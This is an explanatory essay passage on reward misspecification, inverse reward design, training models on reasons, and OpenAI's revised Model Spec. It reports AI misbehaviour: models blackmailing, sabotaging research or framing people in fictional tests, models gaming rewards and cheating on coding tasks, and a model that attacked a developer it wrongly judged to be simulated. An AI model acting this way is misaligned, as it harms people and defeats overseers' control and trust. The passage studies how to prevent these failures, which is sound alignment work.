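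It is also unclear how much the penalties achieved alone, because the second robot trained for 800 attempts instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the unrepaired robot's. Osei tested the trained robots on only one layout. The guarantee also depends on the designer knowing every exploit, which was possible here because Osei had planned them. A robot in a real house might find one the designer had not foreseen, such as pushing dirt under the sofa.

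### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A different approach is to stop the system from taking its reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot treats its reward as evidence about what the designer wants. This evidence is reliable only in the settings the designer considered. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the key assumption that designers are likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment.

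Let r be the reward the designer wrote, r* the reward they truly want, and M the environment they had in mind. By Bayes' rule, which describes how to update beliefs on new evidence:

P(r* | r, M) ∝ P(r | r*, M) × P(r*)

The last term is how likely r* seemed to the robot before it saw the written reward. The term before it is how likely the designer would be to write r if they wanted r*. In the model, this likelihood grows exponentially with the true reward the robot would earn in M by following r.

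In the best-known example, a designer pictures a landscape of dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that sends a robot along the paths to its target. The robot is then deployed somewhere that also has lava, which the reward doesn't mention, and if it takes the reward literally, it walks straight across the lava.

Suppose the designer's map offers a path of 10 dirt squares or a short cut across 6 grass squares. Each dirt square costs 1 point. The robot starts out unsure whether a grass square costs 1 point or 3, and whether lava is harmless or deadly, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. The designer could have written a reward that keeps the robot on the path or one that sends it across the grass, and chose the path. If a designer's chance of choosing each option is proportional to e raised to half the true reward it earns, the robot's beliefs change as follows:

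| Possibility | Chance before | Chance the designer would choose the path | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3 | 50% | 98% | 89% |
| Grass costs 1 | 50% | 12% | 11% |
| Lava is deadly | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Lava is harmless | 50% | 55% | 50% |

The robot becomes fairly sure that the designer wants it to keep off the grass. It learns nothing about lava, because the map had none and the designer would have chosen the same reward whether lava was good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the robot to avoid states whose true reward is this uncertain, so it goes around the lava.

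This can prevent harm from either failure. The designer might have wrongly assumed that the robot would only meet dirt and grass, or might have expected it to cross lava but never considered that the heat could damage it. The robot can hold back without knowing which mistake the designer made.

However, the method can turn an omission into false evidence. Suppose the designer's training room contained a vase, the robot broke it in every trial, and the designer was watching only the boxes. The robot will infer that the designer accepted the breakage, since they chose a reward that caused it. The owner of the bottle factory has the same problem, because the method would treat months of unsold bottles as a sign that he wanted them. Inverse reward design protects values that were never at risk in the training setting, but not values that were at risk there without the designer noticing.

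The robot also needs some feature that distinguishes lava from dirt, or it cannot detect that it has moved onto unfamiliar terrain. And a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar may be of little use in a mostly unfamiliar place.

### Giving reasons as well as rules

People often handle unexpected cases by thinking about why a rule exists, as Fuller argued with his example of the truck in the park. If an author explains that dogs are banned because they bark, the reader can use that reason to judge whether the ban covers guide dogs. Reasons can also help with an omitted value if they include a concern that no rule covers. But they can't supply a concern the author never thought of, and they can be as badly worded as rules.

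Anthropic's constitution now sets out both how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on reasons works better than training on correct behaviour alone. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of runs.

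Kutasov and colleagues blame gaps in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but it did not prepare the models to act as agents. The developers apparently expected the training to cover more situations than it did.

They tried several repairs:

| Training | Rate before | Rate after |
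|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of refusing a very similar temptation | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discussed ethics and values | 22% | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, plus stories of AIs behaving well | 65% | 19% |

The last row gives only the blackmail rate, so it is not comparable with the others. The advice examples worked as well as the large set with about 1/28 of the text, even though the model in them was only advising someone and faced no temptation itself. Training on them also improved the results of a broader audit, whereas training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

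The advice results depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%. This supports the case for teaching reasons, but rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their results. They also do not believe that these methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training exercises encouraged it. Developers who teach reasons would therefore still need to fix the exercises that may have taught models to cheat on coding tasks.

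### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. A value this broad could protect an outsider whom neither the user nor OpenAI had considered.

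Purpose already had a role in the earlier version. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the aims stated at the start of the Spec should settle doubts about how to apply its rules.

The revised Spec also limits how far a model may go in guessing what people want. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model fails in the cases its users "did not fully anticipate" if it follows instructions only literally. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The Spec therefore tells the model to point out overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person. For example, it might suggest that the user could regret sending an angry email.

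Asking the user works for both failures because the user may have predicted the consequences wrongly or may never have considered the recipient's feelings. It also helps when the aim is unsettled, since the user can form a view instead of having the model supply one. But it requires someone to be available to answer, which may not be the case when an agent is several hours into a task.

A new rule in the Spec requires OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This closes the kind of gap that appeared in the Mythos 5 incident, when a model reasoned its way to the false conclusion that a real developer was simulated. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, and he has a point. Harm to a developer whom the model is deliberately attacking is arguably a direct effect, so a narrow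 reading of the rule could exclude it.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example clarifies a rule's coverage only if readers might otherwise have disagreed about that case. The disputed requests that Zhang and colleagues collected would be a good source of such examples.

A better Spec also has no effect until models learn to follow it in training. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

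### Whether the training carries over

Anthropic's researchers differ in emphasis on how well this kind of training works. In December 2026, seven months after "Teaching Claude Why", Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carried over and some did not. Documents and stories reduced blackmail by more than two thirds but left it at 19%. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what its constitution says about Claude without fully applying it to itself.

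There is also evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each problem, and the improvements held on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

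These were well-defined problems that already had benchmarks, so somebody had worked out what to look for. The study is therefore encouraging about failures that people have identified, but less informative about values that nobody has noticed are missing.

### Using the wrong repair

A repair meant for one failure can sometimes fix the other. For the help desk whose owner forgot courtesy, the direct repair is to add courtesy to the proxy. Suppose the owner instead bans each kind of rudeness that callers complain about, and each ban raises the lowest courtesy score the software can reach. Raising that minimum from −5 to 3 would increase true utility from 2.17 to 9, the best possible result.

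So patching an omission case by case can work only if the bans cover most of the ways to be rude. If there are 20 equally good ways to save time by being rude and the owner bans one a week, the software can go on being rude for months. One ban was enough for the tokamak because the strain came from a particular set of coils.

In the blackmail tests, training on very similar temptations cut misbehaviour by only about a third, and even the versions that did better on the test did not improve results on the separate audits. The original failure was probably misjudged coverage, since Anthropic had not forgotten that blackmail is wrong. Case-by-case repair should suit that kind of failure, yet it did badly here. The number of unforeseen cases that remain seems to matter at least as much as why the author failed to foresee them.

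The opposite mismatch is to add a new value when the fault is a badly drawn term. In the highway example, the city rewards its software for highway speed, and the software pushes cars onto local streets. Suppose officials decide they forgot about residents' peace and quiet, and subtract points for every thousand cars on local streets. Each thousand cars moved off the highway still adds 15 km/h to the highway speed. If the penalty is below 15 points, the software keeps emptying the highway. If it is above 15, the software puts all 6,000 cars on the highway, where the average trip takes 30 minutes. No penalty makes the software prefer the plan with 14.7-minute trips. Redrawing the original term to measure the average speed of all the cars makes it prefer that plan, without adding a new value.

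Adding a new value could also have hidden the fault in the health-care algorithm. If the developers had kept cost as the target and added a quota for Black patients, the programme would have admitted more of them but still favoured the most expensive patients within each group over people who were ill and had received little care. Changing the target to include health addressed the error itself.

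New values can also conflict with those already in the specification, as Zhang and colleagues found with the principles in the Model Spec.

Adding a term sometimes repairs misjudged coverage. In CoastRunners, a large enough bonus for finishing probably would have worked. But such a bonus adds no new value, because it only expresses the designers' original aim better.
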